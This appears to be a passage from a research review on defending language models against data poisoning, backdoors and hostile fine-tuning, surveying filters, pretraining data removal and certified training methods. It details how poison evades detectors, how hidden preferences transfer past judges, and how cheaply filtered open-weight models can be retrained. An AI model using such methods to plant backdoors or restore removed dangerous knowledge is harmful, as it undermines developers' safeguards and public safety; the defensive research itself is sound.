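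The filter needs both the rescaling and the robust estimate. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case in which the filter fails without rescaling. It also fails there if an ordinary estimate replaces the robust one, because rescaling then flattens the poison along with everything else, and the filter does no better than a random guess at finding the poison's direction. Even with both parts, SPECTRE doesn't always work. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on small synthetic datasets meant to stand in for larger ones. SPECTRE made the poison stand out in some, but couldn't separate poisoned from clean examples in the one made from CIFAR-10.

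### A backdoor can look like any other feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no detector can distinguish a backdoor from the other features a classifier learns without assumptions about the data or the attack, because all of them are features that predict a label.

They demonstrated this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by pasting hats onto some of the cat pictures and leaving the labels unchanged. A model trained on the result tended to classify any picture with an added hat as a cat. The hat was a working trigger, but each altered image was still a plausible, correctly labelled photograph of a cat in a hat. They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to an ordinary picture can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", because of how that class happens to look in the data.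 A filter would therefore need some basis for flagging the hats but not the tennis balls.

Every defence therefore makes an assumption, stated or not, that an attacker can try to violate. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE assume that poisoned and clean examples separate inside the network, but adaptive attacks can blur that separation. Other defences assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, and a trigger such as a hat breaks that assumption. Some assume that poisoned examples don't help the model on clean data, but carefully made examples with correct labels can help. A few assume that common features are enough for good accuracy. This allows a guarantee without detecting poisoned examples, but real models also need rare features.

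Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength by what one more example does. If g(k) is the model's average output on examples with some feature, when exactly k training examples have that feature, then its strength at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

To illustrate this, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10, though the detector uses an approximation that needs less computation. It removes the examples that carry the strongest feature, and it worked against a range of standard attacks. They argue that if a natural feature is stronger than the planted one, it would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to single out the planted one.

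That reply is fair if the aim is to stop anyone from controlling the model, but it does not help a developer who wants to know whether someone has tampered with the data. Clean data also has a strongest feature, and removing it may remove something the model needs.

### Filters tested in 2026

The best recent result is for data that pairs images with text. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for properties that poison needs in order to work. A small number of examples can redirect a model only if they reinforce one another, for instance by repeating a phrase or linking one kind of picture to another kind of caption. TraceGuard measures this reinforcement with an existing public model, so the developer doesn't have to train on the suspect data first. For each example, it finds the ten most similar images and checks whether their captions resemble the example's own. It also measures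 how often phrases recur across the dataset, and whether deleting a phrase would make the caption fit its neighbours better. Examples that look suspicious on several measures are candidates for removal, and the method uses the data to determine how many to remove.

Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed on average 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The method with the next-highest recall removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. Models trained on the data TraceGuard kept had an attack success rate (or the nearest equivalent) of at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations.

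TraceGuard failed in some cases that aren't apparent from its average results. In one configuration it caught 91.3% of the poison, but the attack's success rate was 94.0%, about the same as the 93.1% before filtering. When the developers varied the amount of poison in one attack, the filter missed it at all four rates they tried below 5%. Developers of large models have most reason to worry about rare poison. TraceGuard also removed 5–10% of the examples from datasets with no poison, or 20% when the data came from mixed sources.

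Li and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. One cut TraceGuard's recall to 1%, but the changes needed to evade the filter also reduced the attack's success rate without any defence from 87.4% to about 8%, which supports the idea behind the method. But another attack cut recall to 12.7% and raised the success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

Fine-tuning data for language models has been harder to filter. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied an attacker who contributes to a shared dataset so that the finished model leaks other people's contributions. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried three anomaly detectors, each applied to the questions, the answers and both together, plus a language model that judged the quality of every example. Five of these ten configurations caught nothing. The best overall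 caught 38.8% of the poisoned examples, but 63% of the examples it flagged were clean. The language-model judge caught 4.1%. The poisoned examples were well-written, on-topic questions and answers with nothing harmful for a judge to notice.

A loss filter can rank poisoned examples as less suspicious than clean ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested one on poison hidden in the kind of training data that developers use to improve their scores on standard tests. It reports the AUROC, the chance that the filter gives a random poisoned example a more suspicious score than a random clean one. A perfect filter would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. This filter scored 0.029 on one dataset and 0.000 on two others, so it almost always ranked the clean example as more suspicious. The model had already learned the poison very well by the time the defender measured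 the loss, so the poisoned examples had low loss. A defender could remove the examples with the lowest loss instead, but would have to know the attack already to know that this would work.

### Language-model judges and paraphrasing

A language model can read every example and judge its meaning, which no distance or loss score can do. It can also rewrite every example to try to destroy anything an attacker hid in it. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested both defences in *Phantom Transfer*, against an attack that leaves almost no readable trace in the data. They instructed a language model to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to ordinary requests. They then deleted every answer in which a keyword search or a language-model judge could find a reference to the target or any fondness for it. The remaining answers were like "59°",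 given in reply to a request to convert a temperature. Models fine-tuned on these answers still came to favour the target, even when they came from a different model family than the model that wrote the answers.

The researchers tested 11 data-level defences, including a control that removed a tenth of the examples at random. Some of the others had help that no real defender would have. One judge was given a full description of the attack, including its target, and one classifier was trained on samples of the actual poison. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, fine-tuned on the filtered data, named the target when asked for its favourite religion, leader and so on. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

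| Defence | Reagan | UK | Catholicism | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 78% | 36% | 66% | 59% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 36% | 72% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 36% | 56% | 57% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 30% | 56% | 49% |
| Judge told of the attack | 68% | 32% | 46% | 55% |
| Every answer paraphrased | 24% | 52% | 32% | 22% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 56% | 36% | 34% | 0% |

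No defence stopped the attack consistently. The informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the share of clean examples that such judges flag by mistake, though it caught every poisoned example in several older attacks. Paraphrasing cut the rate by more than half for three of the four targets on this model, a larger effect than the "marginal" one Draganov and colleagues describe. It did much less on the larger GPT-4.1. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely but not the other three.

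Two features of the experiment limit how far its results generalize. The datasets were wholly poisoned by default, so methods that look for an unusual minority had no clean majority for comparison. The effect also depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. Even the backdoor version, in which the preference appeared only after a mention of Reagan, poisoned half of its 50,000 examples. Someone who can plant a few hundred documents on the web therefore could not use this attack against pretraining. The risk is greater for a company that buys a complete fine-tuning set or has another model write one.

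Nobody yet knows what carries the preference from one model to another. The researchers suggest that models learn similar associations in pretraining, so subtle patterns of wording can be associated with the same target in all of them. If so, the signal is spread over thousands of examples rather than contained in any one, which would explain why a judge finds so little to remove. They recommend also examining the model after training, although their own attempts to do this were less successful on the backdoored models.

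### What a given recall achieves

A filter that misses some poison still makes the attacker do more work. Suppose it has recall r and the attacker places N documents. On average (1 − r)N get through, so an attacker who needs 250 in the training set must place

N = 250 / (1 − r)

With no filter, the attacker needs 250 poisoned documents. The judge that caught 4.1% of the crowdsourced poison would raise that number to 261, and the best of the other filters tested on that poison would raise it to about 410. A filter with 90% recall would raise it to 2,500, and one with TraceGuard's 98.4% recall to about 15,600. Most of the benefit comes from improvements at high recall. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the number of documents the attacker needs, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 2%.

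Combining filters can multiply the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. Graf and colleagues found that about one poisoned web comment in 25 survived the ordinary pipeline. At that rate, an attacker needs 6,250 comments to get 250 through. Adding a poison filter with 90% recall would raise that to 62,500, provided the two filters don't tend to catch the same comments.

The formula assumes that recall stays the same whatever the attacker does. Placing more documents could make a pattern easier to spot. TraceGuard, for example, missed poison when it was rare but caught the same kind when it was common. An attacker who can test documents against a copy of the filter would place only those that pass, so recall measured on other poison would be a poor guide to how many of these documents the filter catches.

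It also assumes that the poisoned documents that get past the filter are as potent as those it catches. Le and colleagues found only a weak link between a filter's recall and the attack success rate after retraining. For CIFAR-10's bird class, a recall of 77% defeated the attack, while in TraceGuard's worst case a recall of 91.3% had no effect on it.

High recall is also easy to achieve, since a filter that removes everything has a recall of 100%. A developer needs to know the false-positive rate at the same setting, and published evaluations often omit it. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) examines filters for a related problem, in which an attacker poisons the documents that a chatbot looks up to answer questions. These filters give each document a score and block those above a threshold. A filter can rank documents well and still have a useless threshold. After the researchers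 padded some poisoned medical documents to the length of clean ones, their own filter still had an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of the poison at the threshold it was set to use. With the threshold moved to allow 5% false positives, it missed 32.1%. They also surveyed 21 published evaluations of such defences and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate at the setting the defence uses.

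## Removing dangerous subjects from pretraining data

Some developers also remove text that nobody has tampered with, because of what it would teach the model. Research on how viruses spread helps doctors and vaccine makers, but a model that has learned enough of it might also help someone make a biological weapon.

Text on dangerous subjects is easier to find than poisoned data because the people who write it, such as virologists publishing a paper, have no reason to disguise it. Even a list of keywords catches much of it. The attacker acts after training, and tries to teach a copy of the finished model what the filter removed. False positives are a bigger worry than they are when filtering for poison, because the filter is most likely to remove ordinary biology and medicine by mistake, and the model needs that text for legitimate work.

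The usual alternative to removing dangerous text is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The knowledge then stays in the weights, and a jailbreak or more training can bring it out. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest case. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that users can fine-tune such a model however they like and switch off any separate program that screens its answers, and that the developer cannot recall the copies.

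### A keyword list and a small classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model that had never learned a subject would be harder to misuse. As a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses, and a collection of 24,453 related documents. Their filter works like this:

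1. A large language model reads the 24,453 documents and lists their key terms.
2. A simple program searches every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training set.
3. A small classifier, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and drops those it scores as dangerous.

Because the classifier reads fewer than one document in ten, it used only 0.83% as much computing as training the model did.

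The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they removed every document the keyword list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a short final stage. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage only, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. Because the keyword list did most of the filtering in both versions, the experiment doesn't show how well a model would resist tampering if the classifier reviewed all its data.

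Neither version lost any noticeable general knowledge. In a blog post about EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the team wrote that this surprised them and that they now think filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

Measuring what the models did not know was harder. Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46% on WMDP-Bio, and the unfiltered model scored only just over 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also tested the models by having them rate each answer without seeing the others, and on this test the filtered models did no better than chance.

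### Ten thousand steps of hostile fine-tuning

To attack the models, the researchers fine-tuned them on the same 24,453 documents for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, all added after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models with those safeguards.

The filtered models also withstood harmless fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia text quickly undid the safeguards added after pretraining, but it taught the filtered models nothing new about the dangerous subject. This matters to a company that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes and doesn't intend to weaken its safeguards.

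The filter had an advantage in this test because it fitted its subject unusually well. Its keywords came from the documents that the researchers later used for the attack, and the questions came from the same benchmark. A developer has to decide what counts as part of a dangerous subject, a problem that O'Brien and colleagues deliberately did not address.

### When the knowledge is in the prompt

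A model can use a fact it never learned in training if the fact appears in its prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Filtering therefore offers little protection if the model can search the web or a user can paste in a document.

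Adding circuit breaking closed this gap. Circuit breaking is a further round of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Suppose h stands for the model's internal values at some layer when it reads a passage, and h′ for the values after the extra training. On harmless text the training keeps h′ close to h. On dangerous text it pushes h′ at right angles to h, so that

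h′ · h ≈ 0

and the later layers can no longer use what the earlier ones worked out. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed the questions even with the answer in front of them. They also did better than models with only a filter when the prompt contained worked examples, and when an attacker altered the internal values directly. Adding latent adversarial training, which trains against such internal alterations, gave broadly similar results.

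No combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That seems fair for this test, since they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. This argument would be less reassuring for a task where the hard part is understanding the passage.

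The weakness could be useful for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer could train one filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a database of the removed material.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text found that their models sometimes became easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can keep out a precise scientific fact because it appears in few documents, whereas a model can be rude or obliging without having learned any particular fact. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has worked for whole fields of science but not for some narrow topics, and that nobody knows whether it can separate offensive from defensive hacking.

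### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter must keep or remove an entire article, even if only a passing remark touches on a dangerous subject, as when an article about water-saving farms mentions that salad can carry *E. coli*. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the words about the dangerous subject. They had reason to think that short passages matter, because GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some French from scraps of it in English web pages.

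Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. A classifier marks each token as medical or not, and training then treats the marked tokens in one of two ways. With loss masking, the model reads them but never learns to predict them. If m_t is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, the loss is

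L = − Σ m_t · log p(x_t | the tokens before it)

Removal also replaces each medical token with a blank placeholder, so the model cannot read it either. Masking keeps sentences intact but lets the model learn something about medicine from context. Removal prevents this but leaves many gaps in the text.

Either way, the filter harmed the models' performance in biology less than a document filter that suppressed medicine equally well. The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and output from one of them described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

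Rathi and Radford express the effect as a "compute slowdown". Take a filtered model and measure its loss on medical text, then ask how much computing an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss:

slowdown = computing spent on the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. The model trained with token removal knew only as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing. The 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation. If training followed the usual recipe, in which computing grows with the square of model size, the smallest unfiltered model (61 million parameters) used about 1/900 of the computing of the largest.

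More importantly, the slowdown measures how little the model knows at the end of pretraining, which doesn't show how hard it is to teach the model the subject afterwards. Rathi and Radford tested that separately by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered one. They compared the results with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal values on the unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal took 13 times as much fine-tuning to undo as RMU, loss masking took 3 times as much, and document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. Document filtering therefore added very little resistance despite its slowdown of 30, far less than the tenfold advantage O'Brien and colleagues found for their document filter. The two studies used different models, baselines and measures of recovery, so neither ratio is a safe guide to other cases.

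Token filtering also made it easier to train models to refuse questions on the removed subject, which developers will want them to do instead of inventing answers. After training to refuse medical questions, token-filtered models refused about twice as many of them as an unfiltered model did, without refusing ordinary requests more often. Document-filtered models refused medical questions and ordinary requests at almost the same rate. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models did better because they only had to distinguish words they had trained on from words they hadn't.

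The classifier disagreed with its reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and adding even a few random errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by flagging more text, but the model then gets somewhat worse at everything else.

### What it costs to undo a filter

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate how much it takes to restore the capabilities that filtering removes. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot learns from text, and biologists use it to make predictions, such as what a mutation will do. Developers usually release these models openly, and some have cited filtering as a reason that is safe, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

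The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. The widest filter, which also removed close relatives of viral proteins, took out 4.8% of the entries. It mainly weakened predictions about viral proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as models trained with them at predicting viral mutations, but 99% as much for other proteins.

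Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored almost all of the lost ability. The most expensive case, the 3-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, which costs $47 to $79 at $4 an hour.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filter on O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost less than $100. They put one full fine-tuning run at about ten processor-hours, or $50. A standard rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, supports them:

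6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

which would cost a little over $40 at the rates in the protein study. The estimate treats 305 million tokens as enough to recover the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues describe the same number as the amount of fine-tuning their models resisted, so full recovery might take more. Even several times more would be cheap.

"Tamper-resistant" therefore means only that filtering lasts longer than safeguards that take almost no effort to remove. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not a large amount, and that anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this hard enough.

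The cost of recovery may rise with model size. In the protein study, recovery took about $15 of computing for a model with 650 million parameters and up to $79 for one with 3 billion. If cost kept growing in proportion to parameter count, a model 100 times larger than the 3-billion-parameter one would need about $8,000, which would deter a hobbyist but not a funded group. The evidence on size is mixed, though, because larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, while Rathi and Radford found the reverse for text.

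The better argument for filtering is that attackers may struggle to get the data they need. All the attacks described above used material that others had already collected. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect an attacker's dataset to require perhaps tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to collect. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents their filter removed.

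How much removing data helps depends on the subject. Most of the relevant protein sequences are already in public databases, so withholding them would achieve little unless the databases restricted access too. Maiwald and colleagues see some promise in such restrictions, because their models mostly needed data from a particular family of viruses to do well on that family. But fine-tuning only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins recovered part of the models' ability to predict viral mutations.

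Filtering probably stops someone who downloads a model, removes its refusals and asks it questions, because the model doesn't contain the answers. It is much less effective against someone who has the missing data and can rent a processor for a day to train the model on it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts filtering among the most durable defences now available for open-weight models, but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

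### Training against the removed data

A filter normally throws away the documents it catches. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of them to make the subject harder to relearn. Their models trained on filtered web text as usual, but after every 50 steps they took one step backwards on the most medical of the removed documents. Such a step raises the loss instead of lowering it:

w ← w + c · η · ∇L_F(w)

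Here L_F is the loss on the removed medical documents, η is the usual step size, and c, which is set to 5 or 3, makes the step larger. Ordinary training between these steps repairs most of the damage to the model's performance on other subjects.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to reach the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. RMU was applied on top of document filtering.

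| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering and RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, DETER required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. General performance hardly changed. Performance on biology fell more than it did under filtering alone, but less than under token removal or RMU.

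Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these amounts are small. By the same rule of thumb and prices as before, training a model this size on 2.09 million tokens costs about four cents. That low cost probably overstates how easily the model regains real ability, since a model can lower its loss on medical papers partly by learning their style. After the longest attack, the DETER model still scored lower on medical questions than the model with only a document filter, but no longer scored lower than the one with token removal. Nobody has tried the method on a model larger than about a billion parameters or on a subject that is actually dangerous.

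### What developers say they filter

OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the company's statement that it filtered the model's pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o.

OpenAI also tried to undo its own safeguards. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and let it browse the web. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level for biology. Casper and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as a case in which filtering was ineffective. They add that such comparisons are difficult because developers often don't report how much data they filtered.

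Descriptions of newer models are vaguer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the EU, describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". It mentions keyword rules and classifiers for illegal content but names no dangerous scientific subject. In August 2025 Anthropic published an experiment that used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released the following July, describes the filtering of the training data only as "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification".

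The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is clearer about what the model's developer removed, mainly sexual content and personal data. The developer left filters for individual harms to future models.

Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could certainly filter this way but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright concerns.

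## Training methods that limit what any one example can do

Attackers can design poisoned examples that a filter will miss. The alternative is to leave the poison in and train in a way that limits how much a few examples can change the result. The defender then doesn't need to know what the poison looks like, only roughly how much of it there could be. Some of these methods split the data among many models and combine their predictions by vote, while others add noise to training, and both kinds come with proofs that limit the effect of a small number of poisoned examples.

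### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed the standard voting method:

1. Assign each training example to one of k parts by a hash, here just a fixed calculation on the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by k and take the remainder.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
3. Show a new input to all k classifiers and return the class with the most votes.

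The part an example is assigned to must depend only on the example itself. If it depended on the example's position in a list, inserting one example at the top could move all the others into different parts and affect every classifier. Training on the same part must also always produce the same classifier, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random numbers that training uses.

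The proof is short. Suppose an attacker inserts or deletes one example. Only one part changes, so the other k − 1 classifiers come out exactly as before, and at most one vote changes. At worst, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. After r insertions or deletions, the gap has narrowed by at most 2r. If the winner had n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction cannot change as long as

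2r < n₁ − n₂

If 180 of 250 classifiers vote "cat", 40 vote "dog" and 30 vote "frog", the gap between the top two is 140. Inserting or deleting 69 training examples therefore cannot change the answer, while 70 changes could produce a tie at 110 votes each. Levine and Feizi give ties to whichever class comes first in a fixed numbering, so the certificate is 70 if "cat" comes before "dog" and 69 otherwise. Altering an example counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different part, so the prediction is safe against about 35 altered examples. Even a unanimous vote would give a certificate of at most 125, half the number of parts.

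The same argument applies to data that has already been poisoned. If someone has added 69 examples to the data behind this vote, the clean data alone would still have given "cat". *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the argument also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool classifiers trained on clean data.

### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

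Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German road signs (GTSRB). Certified accuracy at r changes is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certificate of at least r. The last column of the table shows how many insertions or deletions the method can withstand while keeping certified accuracy at 50%.

| Image set | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
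|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Fifty examples are enough for a model to learn to recognize digits but not photographs. The networks that Tran and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10 got 92% to 93% of ordinary images right, so voting lowers accuracy by more than 20 points. Voting makes half the test images safe against nine insertions, but the attacks in Tran's study used 250 or 500.

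Accuracy falls much less if the attacker can change only the labels, as when a company collects its own photographs and pays outsiders to label them. Every classifier can then learn general features from all the images without using their labels. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi's version for this case kept 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and withstood 392 changed labels by the same measure.

These certificates are also pessimistic, because the proof assumes that one bad example is enough to change a classifier's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many labels an attacker would have to flip in each part to change that vote. On CIFAR-10, their median certificate was 219 flipped labels with 10 parts but only 173 with 1,000. In several comparisons, a single model trained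 on all the data had higher certified accuracy than the vote, so they doubt that splitting the data always helps. Their main results cover only flipped labels and are exact only for infinitely wide networks, which real networks approximate more closely as their layers get wider.

### Finite Aggregation

In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) obtain larger certificates by training several classifiers on each example. They split the data into k × d parts and train k × d classifiers, using each part for d of them. Each classifier still trains on 1/k of the data, and each example still influences 1/k of the votes.

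The gain comes from knowing which classifiers share an example. Under the original method, an attacker can put each poisoned example in a part whose classifier votes for the winner, so each one narrows the gap by two votes. Under Finite Aggregation, each example reaches a fixed group of d classifiers, and few groups are unanimous. Suppose that in a group of 32, 20 vote "cat", 8 "dog" and 4 "frog", and the attacker wants "dog" to beat "cat". Switching a "cat" vote to "dog" narrows the gap by two, switching a "frog" vote narrows it by one, and the 8 "dog" votes add nothing. Controlling the whole group therefore narrows the gap by 44 votes, compared with 64 if all 32 had voted "cat".

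With k = 50 and d = 32, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, and ordinary accuracy stayed at about 70%. The largest gain on any of the three image sets was 4.8 points. But this version requires 1,600 classifiers instead of 50. Levine and Feizi report a training time of a minute and a half per classifier, so training on a single processor would take about 40 hours instead of 75 minutes.

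*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence with N training examples can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, both voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided they use the most efficient learner. Models that learn from fewer examples would then improve the defence more than better voting schemes would.

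### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Differential privacy, whose original purpose is to protect individual records, makes training partly random, so the same data can produce many different models. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one example, and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, pointed out that the guarantee also limits poisoning. If S is the set of models with a certain backdoor, adding one example can hardly raise the probability that training produces a model in S.

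The usual way to train a network like this changes each training step. The program computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each of the B examples in a batch, the group of examples it uses for that step. It clips any gradient longer than a limit C, shrinking it to length C. It then adds the gradients together, adds random noise in proportion to C, and takes the average:

w ← w − η · (1/B) · (Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise)

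Even an extreme example can contribute at most C to the sum, and the noise makes a contribution of that size hard to distinguish from chance.

For several poisoned examples, apply the definition repeatedly. Let D₀ be the clean data, and change one example at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on up to D_k. If δ is zero, each change multiplies the probability of a model in S by at most e^ε, so

P(M(D_k) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D_{k−1}) ∈ S) ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · P(M(D₀) ∈ S)

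At ε = 0.1, a strict setting, the factor e^(kε) for k = 10 poisoned examples is e¹, or about 2.7. If clean training has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the bad behaviour, poisoned training has at most a 2.7-in-a-million chance. For 250 poisoned examples, the factor is e²⁵, or about 72 billion. The upper bound on the probability is then 72,000, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

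Ma and colleagues also use the bound to calculate how many examples an attacker needs. To multiply the probability of an outcome by τ, an attacker must change at least (ln τ)/ε examples, so a thousandfold increase at ε = 0.1 takes at least 70. A δ above zero weakens the guarantee further. Their attacks on simple private models worked once they could poison enough of the data, but did less damage than the theory allows. The real protection may therefore be stronger than the bound, though nobody can rely on that.

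### Why developers don't pretrain this way

Certifying a prediction against 250 poisoned examples requires splitting the training data into at least 500 parts and training a model on each. Dividing the 260 billion tokens behind Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model this way would leave 520 million tokens per model, enough for only 26 million parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Every answer would require running all 500 models, each too small to be much use as a chatbot.

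Differentially private pretraining is possible but takes a great deal of compute. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained entirely this way, with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The noise added to the sum does not grow with the batch, so its relative effect shrinks as the batch gets bigger. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) found that the best batch size for a small language model rose from 32–64 to 1,024–4,096 under differential privacy. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences, spread over 2,048 chips. Over 100,000 steps, the model trained on about 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through its training data.

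Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma correctly answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, while Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, correctly answered 40%. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), VaultGemma averaged 39.5% for factual accuracy on science topics, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3.

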